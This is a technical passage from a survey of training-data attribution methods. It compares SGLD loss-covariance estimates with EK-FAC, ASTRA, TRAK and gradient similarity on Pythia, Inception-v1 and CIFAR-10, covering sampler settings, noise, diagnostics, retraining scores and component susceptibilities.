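The table gives the settings for five sets of runs. Pythia-2.8B was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and Inception-v1 is an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The arithmetic model is a small two-layer transformer that Adam and colleagues trained on addition and division modulo 97. The last column is $2/(\eta\gamma)$, calculated from the published values for the plain update.

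| Run | Batch | Chains × draws | Burn-in | $\eta$ | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Decay in flat directions (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, token pairs (Kreer and colleagues) | 64 | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 7,000 | 357 |
| Pythia models of several sizes, scaling runs (Kreer and colleagues) | 32 | 4 × 500 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 1,333 |
| Inception-v1 (Kreer and colleagues) | 256 | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
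| Inception-v1 (Adam and colleagues) | 256 | 15 × 500 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Arithmetic transformer (Adam and colleagues) | 512 | 30 × 800 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 | 30,000 | 333 |

Along flat directions, a chain lasts fifty decay times in the image runs, about three in the main Pythia-2.8B run, and less than half of one in the scaling runs. With the scaling settings, a chain without a preconditioner would still be spreading out along these directions when it stopped, at about half of the intended variance, so the length of the run would limit the spread of the weights along with $\gamma$. A preconditioner changes these figures for each weight, so they may not describe the published runs, but they may explain why language models are harder to sample.

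The settings also determine which quantity the sampler estimates. In a flat direction, the local posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which is 0.012 in the main Pythia-2.8B run and 0.058 in the scaling runs. The main run and the scaling runs therefore sample neighbourhoods of quite different widths, so there is no reason to expect the same covariances from both.

More recent work uses the same method with different settings. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion weights, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a step size of 10⁻⁷, $n\beta = 300$ and a much tighter $\gamma = 50{,}000$. The language-model runs in *Patterning* (2026) use the same $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ as the scaling runs, but cut the step size by half an order of magnitude from earlier work and raise the number of draws by the same factor. This takes more compute and reduces the error from large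 steps, but it doesn't give more independent draws, because the step size times the number of steps stays the same.

In most of their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights and held the rest at their trained values. In the scaling runs, and in one further set of examples from Pythia-2.8B, they also varied the weights of the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Varying only the attention weights saves effort, but two tokens that rely on the same MLP weights may then show no covariance.

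There is good reason to hold fixed at least the unembedding, the weights that produce the output probabilities. In Adam and colleagues' image experiments, noise in those weights made the losses on all images with the same label rise and fall together, and at some settings this dominated the correlations. Ten SGLD steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels perfectly. In a language model the label is the next token, so sampling the unembedding could presumably make every occurrence of "the" look related to every other.

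### The cost for 60,000 tokens

The scaling runs scored 400 sequences from the Pile, padded or cut to 150 tokens, at 2,000 draws. That makes 60,000 tokens (ignoring the separate query texts, and the fact that the first token of each sequence has no loss). Stored as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, the losses need

$$60{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 0.48 \text{ GB}$$

and the full covariance matrix needs

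$$60{,}000 \times 60{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 14.4 \text{ GB}$$

There is rarely a reason to store the second matrix, because it can be computed from the losses. Any row takes about 120 million multiplications, which a GPU can do in a fraction of a second. Kreer and colleagues also mention updating the covariances as the draws come in, without keeping the losses, but this saves memory only when there are more draws than data points.

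The matrix has 60,000 rows but a rank of at most 1,999, because it is built from 2,000 columns and subtracting the means removes one degree of freedom. At least 58,001 of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, regardless of the network. The number of independent patterns measured in such a matrix depends partly on the number of draws.

Scoring takes most of the computing time. Each step needs gradients on 32 sequences and, for scoring, forward passes on 400. If a gradient takes about as long as three forward passes and all the sequences are the same length, scoring takes about four fifths of the computing time. Scoring only every fifth draw would cut scoring time by 80% and probably lose little information, since neighbouring draws are nearly the same network. Adam and colleagues needed three hours on four A100 GPUs to compute their ImageNet matrix, with 10,000 images and 7,500 draws. For the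 largest Pythia models, the scaling runs were still far faster than fitting an approximate inverse Hessian.

### How much of the matrix is noise

Suppose two tokens have nothing to do with each other. With $N$ independent draws, their estimated correlation still differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, and successive SGLD draws are far from independent. If each loss has a correlation of $\rho$ with its own value one draw earlier, $N$ draws are worth roughly

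$$N\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

independent ones for this purpose. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 2,000 draws are worth about 210.

As an illustration, the next table shows how many of the 1.8 billion pairs among the 60,000 tokens would have an estimated correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance if all the pairs were unrelated and the losses were normally distributed.

| Effective draws | Typical error | Pairs beyond ±0.2 by chance |
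|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | about 300 million |
| 200 | 0.07 | about 8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | fewer than one |

With 200 effective draws, a typical token would have about 135 unrelated tokens correlated with it at 0.2 or more, so its nearest neighbours could be mostly chance matches unless the real correlations are much higher. Getting the expected number of chance pairs in the whole matrix below one would require a cutoff of about 0.42. Given the decay times above, 2,000 draws from a language model may yield fewer than 200 effective draws. Kreer and colleagues found interpretable pairs with as few as 100 to 1,000 total draws, which is compatible with these figures because the pairs at the very top of a list are the most likely to have a strong real correlation.

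### Recognising a failed run

The first diagnostic is the loss trace, which plots the average loss against the step number for each chain. In a healthy run, the loss rises from the trained network's level and then fluctuates around a plateau. In a diverging run, it shoots up, often until the numbers overflow and the program returns NaN ("not a number"). A step size that is too small is easier to miss. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the chain may then stay frozen near its start, producing a flat trace that looks stable. The paper gives typical budgets of 4 to 8 chains, 200 to 1,000 draws per chain and 100 to 500 burn-in steps, and advises reporting the effective number of draws.

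Slow drift in the losses can distort the estimated correlations more than its appearance suggests. All chains start at $w^*$, where the loss is low, so at first the losses on most tokens rise together. If two losses both rise steadily for the whole run, their estimated correlation is 1, regardless of how the tokens are related. A long enough burn-in removes this shared rise. In the image-model sweeps of Kreer and colleagues, the influence scores predicted retraining about equally well across settings when they discarded the first 100 steps and the trace had converged. They did not find this stability for a language model.

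Comparing chains catches drift that a single trace may hide, and the way the chains are combined also affects the estimated correlations. Adam and colleagues pool all draws and subtract one overall mean. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same sampler to components of a small language model, computes the covariance within each chain and then averages over the chains. Suppose the losses for tokens A and C from the running example average 0.4 and 0.20 in one long chain, and 0.6 and 0.24 in another (these numbers are invented). Within each chain the two losses are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.1 for A and 0.02 for C. The per-chain method then gives a correlation of zero, while the pooled method gives 0.5, entirely because both average losses are higher in the second chain.

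Both methods have flaws. If the chains have moved to different parts of the local posterior, the gap between them is real variation, but two chains are far too few to measure it. The per-chain method avoids the noise in that estimate but ignores any variation that takes longer than one chain to appear. When the two methods give very different results, the chains are too short.

The remaining check is whether the result changes with more draws. To compare whole matrices, Adam and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the row and column means from two matrices, flattens each into a vector, and takes the cosine similarity of the vectors. A CKA of 1 means the centred matrices have the same pattern up to scale. On Inception-v1, they compared the loss kernel after a given number of draws with the kernel at the end of the run, and found that it converged faster for higher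 $\gamma$, as expected from the decay time $2/(\eta\gamma)$. They also compared kernels computed at different $\gamma$, which became nearly identical once $\gamma$ reached somewhere between 900 and 1,500. Below that range, $\gamma$ affects which images count as similar.

Comparing the matrix partway through a run with the final matrix is a lenient test, because the final matrix includes the earlier draws. Even if the matrix were pure noise, the halfway version would have a CKA of about 0.71 with the final one. A stricter test compares a matrix computed from half of the chains with one computed from the other half. For pure noise, that CKA would be close to zero. Even in the stricter test, a high CKA doesn't show that the value for any particular pair is reliable, because CKA summarises the whole matrix.

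There is no rule yet for choosing $\eta$, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ in advance. For networks trained on simulated physical systems, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes searching a logarithmic grid over all three at several checkpoints until one setting gave healthy sampling at each, then inspecting the loss traces at every checkpoint. It lists better tuning as future work.

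### Testing samplers against a known answer

A chain can pass all these checks and still sample the wrong distribution. Testing for this requires a network where some property of the local posterior is known exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built such a test in *From Global to Local* around the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the allowed loss margin shrinks.

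In a one-weight model with training loss $w^4$, the weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the volume scales as $\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the coefficient is ¼. With a loss of $w^2$ it would be ½, and for a regular model with $d$ weights it is $d/2$. The estimate from draws is $n\beta$ times the difference between their average loss and the loss at $w^*$. In the $w^4$ model, this is $n\beta$ times the posterior average of $w^4$, which is also ¼.

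Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of weights give the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Recent theorems give the coefficient exactly. Each sampler ran a single chain per estimate, on networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights at the most degenerate minima and on networks of up to about 10,000 weights at more typical ones.

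Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSprop-SGLD and a similar sampler based on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range, varied less between runs, and more often ranked two networks in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSprop-SGLD because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above the maximum possible value of $d/2$ and its loss traces show large spikes, while the Adam-based sampler gets gradually worse with no obvious sign of it. They saw something similar for attention heads in a four-layer language model, where no exact answer exists. RMSprop-SGLD gave consistent estimates over training and returned NaN when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

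The preferred samplers are biased too. At the more typical minima, both adaptive methods overestimated the coefficient, while plain SGLD was accurate. At the most degenerate minima, plain SGLD underestimated it. The test covers only this coefficient, which depends on the average loss. A sampler could estimate that average accurately and still misestimate how the losses on two particular tokens vary together. Nobody seems to have run a comparable benchmark for covariances.

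There is also no theorem guaranteeing that SGLD converges here. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, or something similar, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer break this condition. The $w^4$ model breaks it as well. With a step size of 0.01 and no noise, the update is $w - 0.02\,w^3$, which takes $w = 11$ to −15.6, then to 60.6, and then diverges. But the update diverges only when $|w| > 10$, where the posterior density is less than $e^{-10{,}000}$ times its value at zero, so a chain that starts near zero will in practice never get there. Local sampling may work in larger networks for a similar reason, but Hitchcock and Hoogland leave the explanation as an open problem.

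Importance weighting avoids chains by taking independent draws from the localization distribution alone and weighting each by $e^{-\beta L}$, so there is no burn-in or correlation between draws. But when low-loss parameters are rare, a few draws receive nearly all the importance weight. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that its importance-weighted estimates of the learning coefficient passed their diagnostics only where the posterior stayed close to the localization distribution. For larger inverse temperatures it samples the local posterior directly, for seven attention heads and MLP layers at six training checkpoints.

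Estimates from those direct samples can also be compared with a quadratic approximation based on the Fisher information matrix. At the smallest of three radii, the two estimates agreed to within 1.2% at every temperature and checkpoint. In the MLP layer examined most closely, they differed most at a large radius and a moderate temperature. This makes $\gamma$ hard to choose, because a tight neighbourhood is easy to sample and check against the quadratic formula, but the covariances there probably contain little that a Hessian-based estimate would miss.

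## Choosing between covariance estimates and Hessian-based estimates

Whether sampling is worthwhile depends on how well the Hessian-based estimates perform. In practice, these estimates avoid computing the full Hessian to save compute. EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer, TRAK keeps curvature only within a small random projection of the gradients, gradient similarity ignores curvature, and ASTRA starts from EK-FAC and reduces its error iteratively.

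### How EK-FAC works

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scaled EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In the fit phase, researchers build an approximate Hessian once per model. In the score phase, they use it to compare each query (the text whose loss they want to explain) with each training sequence.

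The fit phase has four steps.

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights near the trained network. $G$ has no negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any dampening $\lambda > 0$.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer.
3. Run the model on a sample of text. For each layer, record the average products of all pairs of inputs (a matrix $A$) and of all pairs of output gradients (a matrix $S$), where an output gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with one of the layer's outputs. Approximate the block by the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, whose entries are products of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $S$.
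4. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which together define a set of directions in the layer's weights. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction and use it as the curvature there.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of $G$ has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one curvature value per weight, 21 million numbers in all.

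To score a query, researchers take the gradient of its loss, divide the component along each direction by the curvature there plus $\lambda$, and take the inner product of the result with the gradient of every training sequence. The division takes little compute once the curvature has been fitted, but computing the training gradients for a whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model. The Anthropic team therefore scored many queries in one pass over the training data. They compressed each processed query gradient to a rank-32 matrix, with little loss of accuracy, so that hundreds could be kept in memory. They also tried searching only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most words with the query, which takes less compute but misses influence between texts that share few words.

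EK-FAC can handle attention layers, because the weight matrices of an attention head are linear maps. Kreer and colleagues describe it as leaving these layers out, but the Anthropic team did so for simplicity. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a test on a small language model with 0.39 million attention weights and 1.18 million MLP weights. Including the attention weights along with the MLP weights raised accuracy from 0.523 to 0.612 and lengthened the fit from 1.14 to 1.17 hours. EK-FAC still leaves out embeddings and normalization layers.

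### TRAK, gradient similarity and ASTRA

*TRAK* (2023) treats the trained network as a linear model whose features are its gradients. Each gradient has one entry per weight, so the method multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. It replaces the Hessian with a small matrix built from these vectors and averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis for models with fewer weights than training examples, the linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. If the vectors are too short, even that separation can fail. Kreer and colleagues mention a successor, TrackStar, that covers a pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights, but its index of compressed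 gradients can take up to 87 terabytes.

Gradient similarity, the inner product of two loss gradients, amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. It requires no fitting and works for any differentiable network, but it ignores curvature.

Extra computing time does not make EK-FAC more accurate. Koh and Liang used an iterative solver instead, which starts from a guess for $v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_f$ and corrects it repeatedly. It converges to the exact answer, but slowly. If the steepest direction has curvature 100 and a flat one has 0.01, the step size must stay below about 1/100, so each step removes only 0.01% of the error in the flat direction, and cutting that error to a third takes about 10,000 steps. ASTRA, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), rescales each correction with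 the EK-FAC curvatures so that the error shrinks at roughly the same rate in all directions. One full-size step from zero gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve on it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, but researchers must repeat these steps for every query.

Wang and colleagues also found that scores for two small image classifiers predicted the results of retraining much less accurately when restricted to the steep directions. Covariance estimates could also lose accuracy by neglecting flat directions, since SGLD explores these most slowly and a large $\gamma$ suppresses them.

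### Time, memory and sources of error

| | One-time cost | Cost of scoring | Extra storage | Weights covered | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Tuning the sampler | Forward passes on every text at every draw | One loss per token and draw | Any | Too few draws, biased sampler |
| EK-FAC | Fit, cubic in layer width | One gradient per text | Eigenvectors and curvatures of each layer | Linear and convolutional layers | Independent layers, Kronecker product |
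| ASTRA | Same fit as EK-FAC | One gradient per text, plus a few hundred steps per query | As EK-FAC | As EK-FAC | Noisy batches, stopping early |
| TRAK | Training several models | One compressed gradient per text and model | Compressed gradients | Any | Linear approximation, projection |
| Gradient similarity | None | One gradient per text | Little | Any | No curvature |

EK-FAC's errors come from the structure it assumes, so fitting it on more data doesn't remove them. Drawing more posterior samples reduces the noise in a covariance estimate, but not the bias from a sampler that explores the wrong distribution.

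In Kreer and colleagues' comparison of running times, the scoring time of EK-FAC grows with the number of training texts times the number of queries. This assumes that researchers recompute the training gradients for every pair. If they reuse the gradients across queries, the slowest step grows only with the number of training texts. The covariance method's running time grows with the number of draws times the combined number of training texts and queries. With a million training texts, 100 queries and 2,000 draws, it needs two billion forward passes, while EK-FAC needs about a million gradient computations after the fit. If each text had 150 tokens, the stored token losses would fill 1.2 terabytes.

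### Predicting the result of retraining

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict the effect of changing the training data. Researchers retrain a model on each of, say, 100 random halves of the training set and record its loss on a query. For each half, they also sum the influence scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the losses, averaged over queries.

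For example, suppose four training examples have influences of −3, −1, 0 and +2 on a query's loss. The subsets {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} have sums of −3, −1, +1 and +2. If retraining on these subsets gives losses of 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two subsets, and the LDS is 0.8.

The appendix of Kreer and colleagues gives a different formula, which correlates predictions and losses across queries for each subset and then averages over subsets. Some test images are hard for every network, so a method could score well by predicting which images are hard, without predicting anything about the effect of the training data. Kreer and colleagues' scores are therefore not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who correlate across subsets.

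Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-9, a convolutional network with about two million weights. They computed the influence of varying fractions of the training images on all 10,000 test images, retrained 100 networks on random subsets, and repeated this with five seeds. The covariance scores performed about as well as those of EK-FAC. They did slightly better when the attribution set (the training images whose influence was measured) was small, and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when it was large. Both methods beat TRAK and gradient similarity throughout, although TRAK ran without its usual averaging over models. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the covariance method, since fitting it to such a small network takes little time.

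The abstract of the conference version calls Kreer and colleagues' retraining results state of the art. But EK-FAC is a weak baseline for convolutional networks, where it needs additional simplifying assumptions. Wang and colleagues, who also used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, measured an LDS of 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA averaged over several trained networks. Kreer and colleagues did not include ASTRA in their retraining tests. Their influence scores also came from a network trained for eight epochs (passes through the data), while the retrained networks were trained for only one.

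The scores varied widely from seed to seed, although the covariance method and EK-FAC agreed within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Noise in retraining could also contribute. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that removing one example changes the distribution of trained networks so little that detecting the difference takes many retrained networks. For this reason, Wang and colleagues retrain on each subset with several seeds and average the results. Their GPT-2 test alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

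The covariance method did poorly in the one retraining test on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Covariance | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The LDS of 0.110 was the best result of a wide hyperparameter search that selected for LDS, so it is probably inflated. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it with better samplers and a better understanding of the hyperparameters.

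Their published settings make this plausible. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and $\gamma$ = 50,000, consecutive draws from plain SGLD would have a correlation of about 0.95 along flat directions. The 1,200 draws would then estimate each correlation about as precisely as 60 independent draws, with a typical error of 0.13. Such a large $\gamma$ also brings the covariance close to gradient similarity on the sampled weights, so the two should score about the same without sampling noise.

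But they have not shown that a better sampler closes the gap, and the choice of which weights to sample may be part of the problem. Fine-tuning changed all the weights of Pythia-14M, but the sampling apparently varied only the attention weights, so the covariances would miss any influence through the MLP layers. Sampling all the weights with many more draws would help separate the two explanations.

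### Speed on larger language models

In the scaling runs, Kreer and colleagues timed the covariance and Hessian-based methods on the same 400 sequences and 18 prompt-completion queries. At the largest size, the covariance method was about 100 times faster and used the same peak GPU memory.

Most of the EK-FAC time went into the fit, which used a million samples of training text. Fewer samples would have taken less time. Part of the work also had to be moved to the CPU to avoid running out of memory, which probably slowed the fit further. The fit only has to be done once, and its results for Pythia-2.8B take up 41 GiB on disk.

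The 100-fold advantage therefore depends on the small number of texts. If scoring takes four fifths of the covariance method's time and EK-FAC's scoring time stays negligible, the two methods would take equally long at roughly 50,000 sequences, or about 8 million tokens. This estimate is rough, but pretraining corpora are thousands of times larger. Kreer, Wu and colleagues similarly conclude on their poster for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution* that the covariance method scales better with model size and EK-FAC scales better with data size.

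The timing test doesn't show whether the faster scores were as accurate as the slower ones, because retraining models of this size to check would have taken too much compute.

### What EK-FAC means by per-token influence

The covariance method gives one score for each pair of a training token and a query token. EK-FAC also gives per-token scores, but its query is usually a whole completion, whose gradient is the sum of the gradients of its token losses. Researchers process this gradient once and compare it with the contribution of each position in the training sequence, so each score measures the effect of one training position on the entire completion. If a training token lowers the loss on one word of the completion and raises the loss on another by the same amount, its score is zero.

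Splitting the query as well would require a separate gradient for each query token. On the training side, Kreer and colleagues note that a naive implementation needs memory proportional to the sequence length, because it carries each token's gradient contribution back to the weights separately.

A subtler problem on the training side is that the contribution at a position includes gradient from the losses on later tokens, so it mixes the effect of predicting the next token with that of providing context for later ones. The Anthropic team had little success interpreting the signs of their per-token scores. They also describe a cleaner version that removes one target token's loss from the training objective. Summing the covariance scores over the query tokens gives the counterpart of this cleaner version. Kreer and colleagues equate the sum with EK-FAC's per-token influence, but this is only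 approximately right for the usual version of that influence.

### Where the two methods disagree

For Inception-v1 on ImageNet, the covariance method and EK-FAC mostly identified similar training images as influential, and the top image was the same in three of the four published examples. The sign of the influence sometimes differed. For a query photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges lowered the loss according to the covariances but raised it according to EK-FAC.

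Kreer and colleagues suspect that both answers are right at different resolutions. Oranges may teach the network to recognise fruit in general, which helps with lemons, and also teach it to tell oranges from lemons, which hurts. An example with two weights shows how the sign can then depend on dampening. Suppose the first weight detects fruit and the second separates lemons from oranges. The lemon's loss gradient is (2, 1), the orange's is (2, −1), and the Hessian has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal. The dampened influence of the orange on the lemon is

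$$-\left(\frac{4}{1 + \lambda} - \frac{1}{0.1 + \lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this equals +6, so the orange hurts. With $\lambda = 1$ it is about −1.1, so the orange helps. The sign changes at $\lambda = 0.2$.

In the Inception-v1 runs, $\gamma$ was 1,000 and $n\beta$ was 10, which corresponds to a dampening of 100 on the Hessian of the average loss. For the CIFAR-10 tests, Kreer and colleagues set the dampening of EK-FAC to 10⁻⁸. If they used a similarly small value for the photographs, the difference in dampening alone could explain the disagreement, without the higher-order terms that only the covariance includes. They propose varying the sampling hyperparameters to test their explanation. Varying the dampening of EK-FAC at the same time would test whether dampening is the cause.

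The images at the bottom of the two rankings also differed. In the covariance ranking, their scores were typically a tenth the size of those at the top, and it was hard to see what the images had in common. EK-FAC scored some images as strongly harmful, with magnitudes about as large as those of the most helpful images.

For language, Kreer and colleagues borrowed a query from the Anthropic paper in which a user asks an AI assistant about its objective function and the assistant answers that it wants to help people. They ranked 400 sequences from the Pile by their influence on the answer in Pythia-2.8B. Neither method's results were easy to interpret. In the covariance ranking, most of the influence came from token overlap. Full stops in the training text covaried with full stops in the answer, "service" with "services" and "serving", and "myself" with "my".

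This probably reflects the model and the text searched as much as the methods. The Anthropic team found the same reliance on shared tokens in a model with 810 million weights. For a query about making paperclips, one of the most influential sequences for that model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, whereas influential sequences for a 52-billion-weight model discussed AI systems that resist human control. The Anthropic team also searched far more text, and a random set of 400 sequences may contain nothing relevant to an assistant's goals. Kreer and colleagues add that summing over the whole answer may make the results harder to interpret, since their token-by-token scores for the same model were clearer.

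Repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results for this query. Kreer and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from the fit phase, which computes gradients on next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. They found the covariance results more consistent, even across different hyperparameters.

### The Hessian formula without a unique optimum

The main theoretical objection to the Hessian formula is that its derivation assumes a single optimum and an invertible Hessian. Defenders of the formula have two replies.

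The Anthropic team uses a reinterpretation by Bae and colleagues, in which the formula approximates a more local change that starts from the trained network and gives an example more weight while penalising changes in the network's outputs and weights. This problem has a definite answer even if training stopped early or many weight settings fit equally well, and the dampened formula approximates that answer to first order. However, the team checked EK-FAC against this local change and not against retraining, and they leave open how well the local change captures what happens in real training.

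Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from training itself. They follow a run step by step and track $r$, the rate at which the weights would move if one example had slightly less weight. Ignoring the randomness of batches, a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates it by

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\, r_t + \eta\, g_i$$

If the run converges, the final $r$ satisfies $Hr = g_i$. This equation can have a solution even if $H$ has no inverse. In the network with weights $a$ and $b$, at $a = b = 1$ all entries of $H$ are 1, and every example's gradient has the form $(c, c)$, so $r = (c/2, c/2)$ is a solution. Moving $r$ along the flat direction gives another solution but doesn't change the predictions.

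They prove that, with random batches too, $r$ converges to the Hessian formula with a pseudoinverse, plus an undetermined part along the flat directions. The pseudoinverse inverts only the directions that have curvature. The theorem requires decaying step sizes and convergence to a local minimum. It also requires that the example's gradient has no component along flat directions, that the nonzero curvatures are bounded away from zero, and that gradient descent approaches the minimum fast enough. In their test on a small regression network, the two calculations had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and flat directions contributed almost nothing.

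The speed condition excludes some singular models. In the model with loss $w^4$, gradient descent approaches zero at about the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is too slow for the theorem. So the theorem covers flat valleys with curved sides but not minima where the curvature vanishes, as it does in this model. The covariance and the Hessian formula differ most at those minima.

Another theorem covers the distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, which is the local posterior without localization. As $\beta$ grows, moving every sample by the Hessian formula's correction becomes the best smooth way to turn samples from this distribution into samples from the one with altered data, up to second-order terms. The theorem requires an example's loss to be the same at all global minima, which is true for a network that fits every training example perfectly but not in general for a language model. The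 Hessian formula describes how the whole distribution moves, but only in the low-temperature limit, while covariance gives the exact first-order change in the mean at any temperature.

The whole distribution of predictions across training runs can matter, not just the average. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the variation between runs. The local posterior can't show such an effect directly, because it describes only the neighbourhood of one trained network.

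With these results, the Hessian's lack of an inverse is no longer a decisive reason to reject Hessian-based methods. The choice between them and covariance estimates depends mostly on compute and measured accuracy.

### Which method to use

For tracing a behaviour back to documents in a large corpus, EK-FAC with training gradients shared between queries is a better choice than the covariance method, which would need thousands of forward passes on every document. For a full pretraining corpus, a compressed index such as TrackStar's is the realistic option if there is enough storage.

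ASTRA is the better choice for predicting what retraining will do if a few hundred extra steps per query are feasible. It is best to average over several trained networks where possible. The gain over EK-FAC is largest for convolutional networks. For language models, the covariance method has not yet beaten gradient similarity in a retraining test, so its scores are a poor basis for deciding which data to remove.

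The covariance method is the better choice for computing a full token-by-token matrix over a few hundred or a few thousand texts, especially for a model with billions of weights, where EK-FAC takes a long time to fit. It also suits networks with layers that EK-FAC doesn't cover, and studies that aim to find which tokens behave alike rather than to predict the loss after retraining.

In any of these cases, gradient similarity is worth computing for the same pairs as a check. It takes little extra work, and if an expensive method gives nearly the same ranking, the curvature is contributing little. The sign of an influence may depend on $\gamma$ or the dampening, so the estimate should be repeated with several values before relying on the sign.

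## Measuring which model components a token depends on

A covariance between the losses on two tokens doesn't show which weights are responsible for it. Baker and colleagues narrow down the source by varying the weights of one component, holding the rest at their trained values, and measuring how a token's loss covaries with the average loss. They call the result a susceptibility, a physics term for how strongly a material responds to an outside field.

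### The definition

Divide the weights $w$ into those of a component $C$, written $v$, and all the others, written $u$. Let $\bar L(w)$ be the average loss over the training tokens. The quantity to track for the component is

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[\bar L(w) - \bar L(w^*)\big]$$

The Dirac delta $\delta(u-u^*)$ freezes all weights outside the component at their trained values. The average of $\phi_C$ is then the typical rise in loss when only the component varies. A small rise means that many changes to the component's weights barely affect the loss. Multiplied by $n\beta$, this average estimates the component's local learning coefficient.

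The susceptibility of component $C$ for token $i$ is

$$\chi_i^C = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_i - \bar L\big)$$

Like the Bayesian influence, $\chi_i^C$ is a derivative. If the data distribution shifts slightly towards token $i$, taking probability from all tokens in proportion, the training loss changes in the direction $\ell_i - \bar L$. The rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes under this shift, divided by $n\beta$, is $\chi_i^C$. Replacing $\phi_C$ with another token's loss, and adding weight to token $i$ without taking any from the rest, gives the Bayesian influence.

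The data can also shift towards a whole body of text, such as legal opinions or code. The response to that shift is the average susceptibility of the tokens in that text. Baker and colleagues checked this by replacing a tenth of the data with each of several text collections in turn, so the average susceptibility should be ten times the response measured directly. Across heads and collections, the fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

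### What the sign means

If weight changes in a component that raise the average loss also tend to raise the loss on a token, the susceptibility is negative, and Baker and colleagues say the component *expresses* the token. If these changes tend to lower the token's loss, the susceptibility is positive and the component *suppresses* the token, perhaps by favouring a different continuation. An induction head should have negative susceptibilities for tokens A and B of the running example, because damaging the head makes repeated phrases harder to complete.

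This reading is right for $-\mathrm{Cov}(\bar L, \ell_i)$, but the definition also subtracts $\bar L$ from the token's loss, which adds the variance of the average loss to every score. A token unrelated to the component therefore gets a positive score, even though the component doesn't suppress it. Baker and colleagues argue that the subtraction drops out later, when they standardize each component's scores by removing their mean over tokens. But removing the mean also moves the zero point, so a positive standardized score means that the token depends on the component less than the average token does, and suppression is only one possible reason.

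### Two kinds of chain

The delta function means that some averages cover only the component's weights and one covers all the weights. Baker and colleagues therefore run restricted chains, in which SGLD changes only the weights of $C$, and full chains, in which it changes everything. With restricted draws $w_t$, full draws $w'_t$ and $D_t = \bar L(w_t) - \bar L(w^*)$, the estimate is

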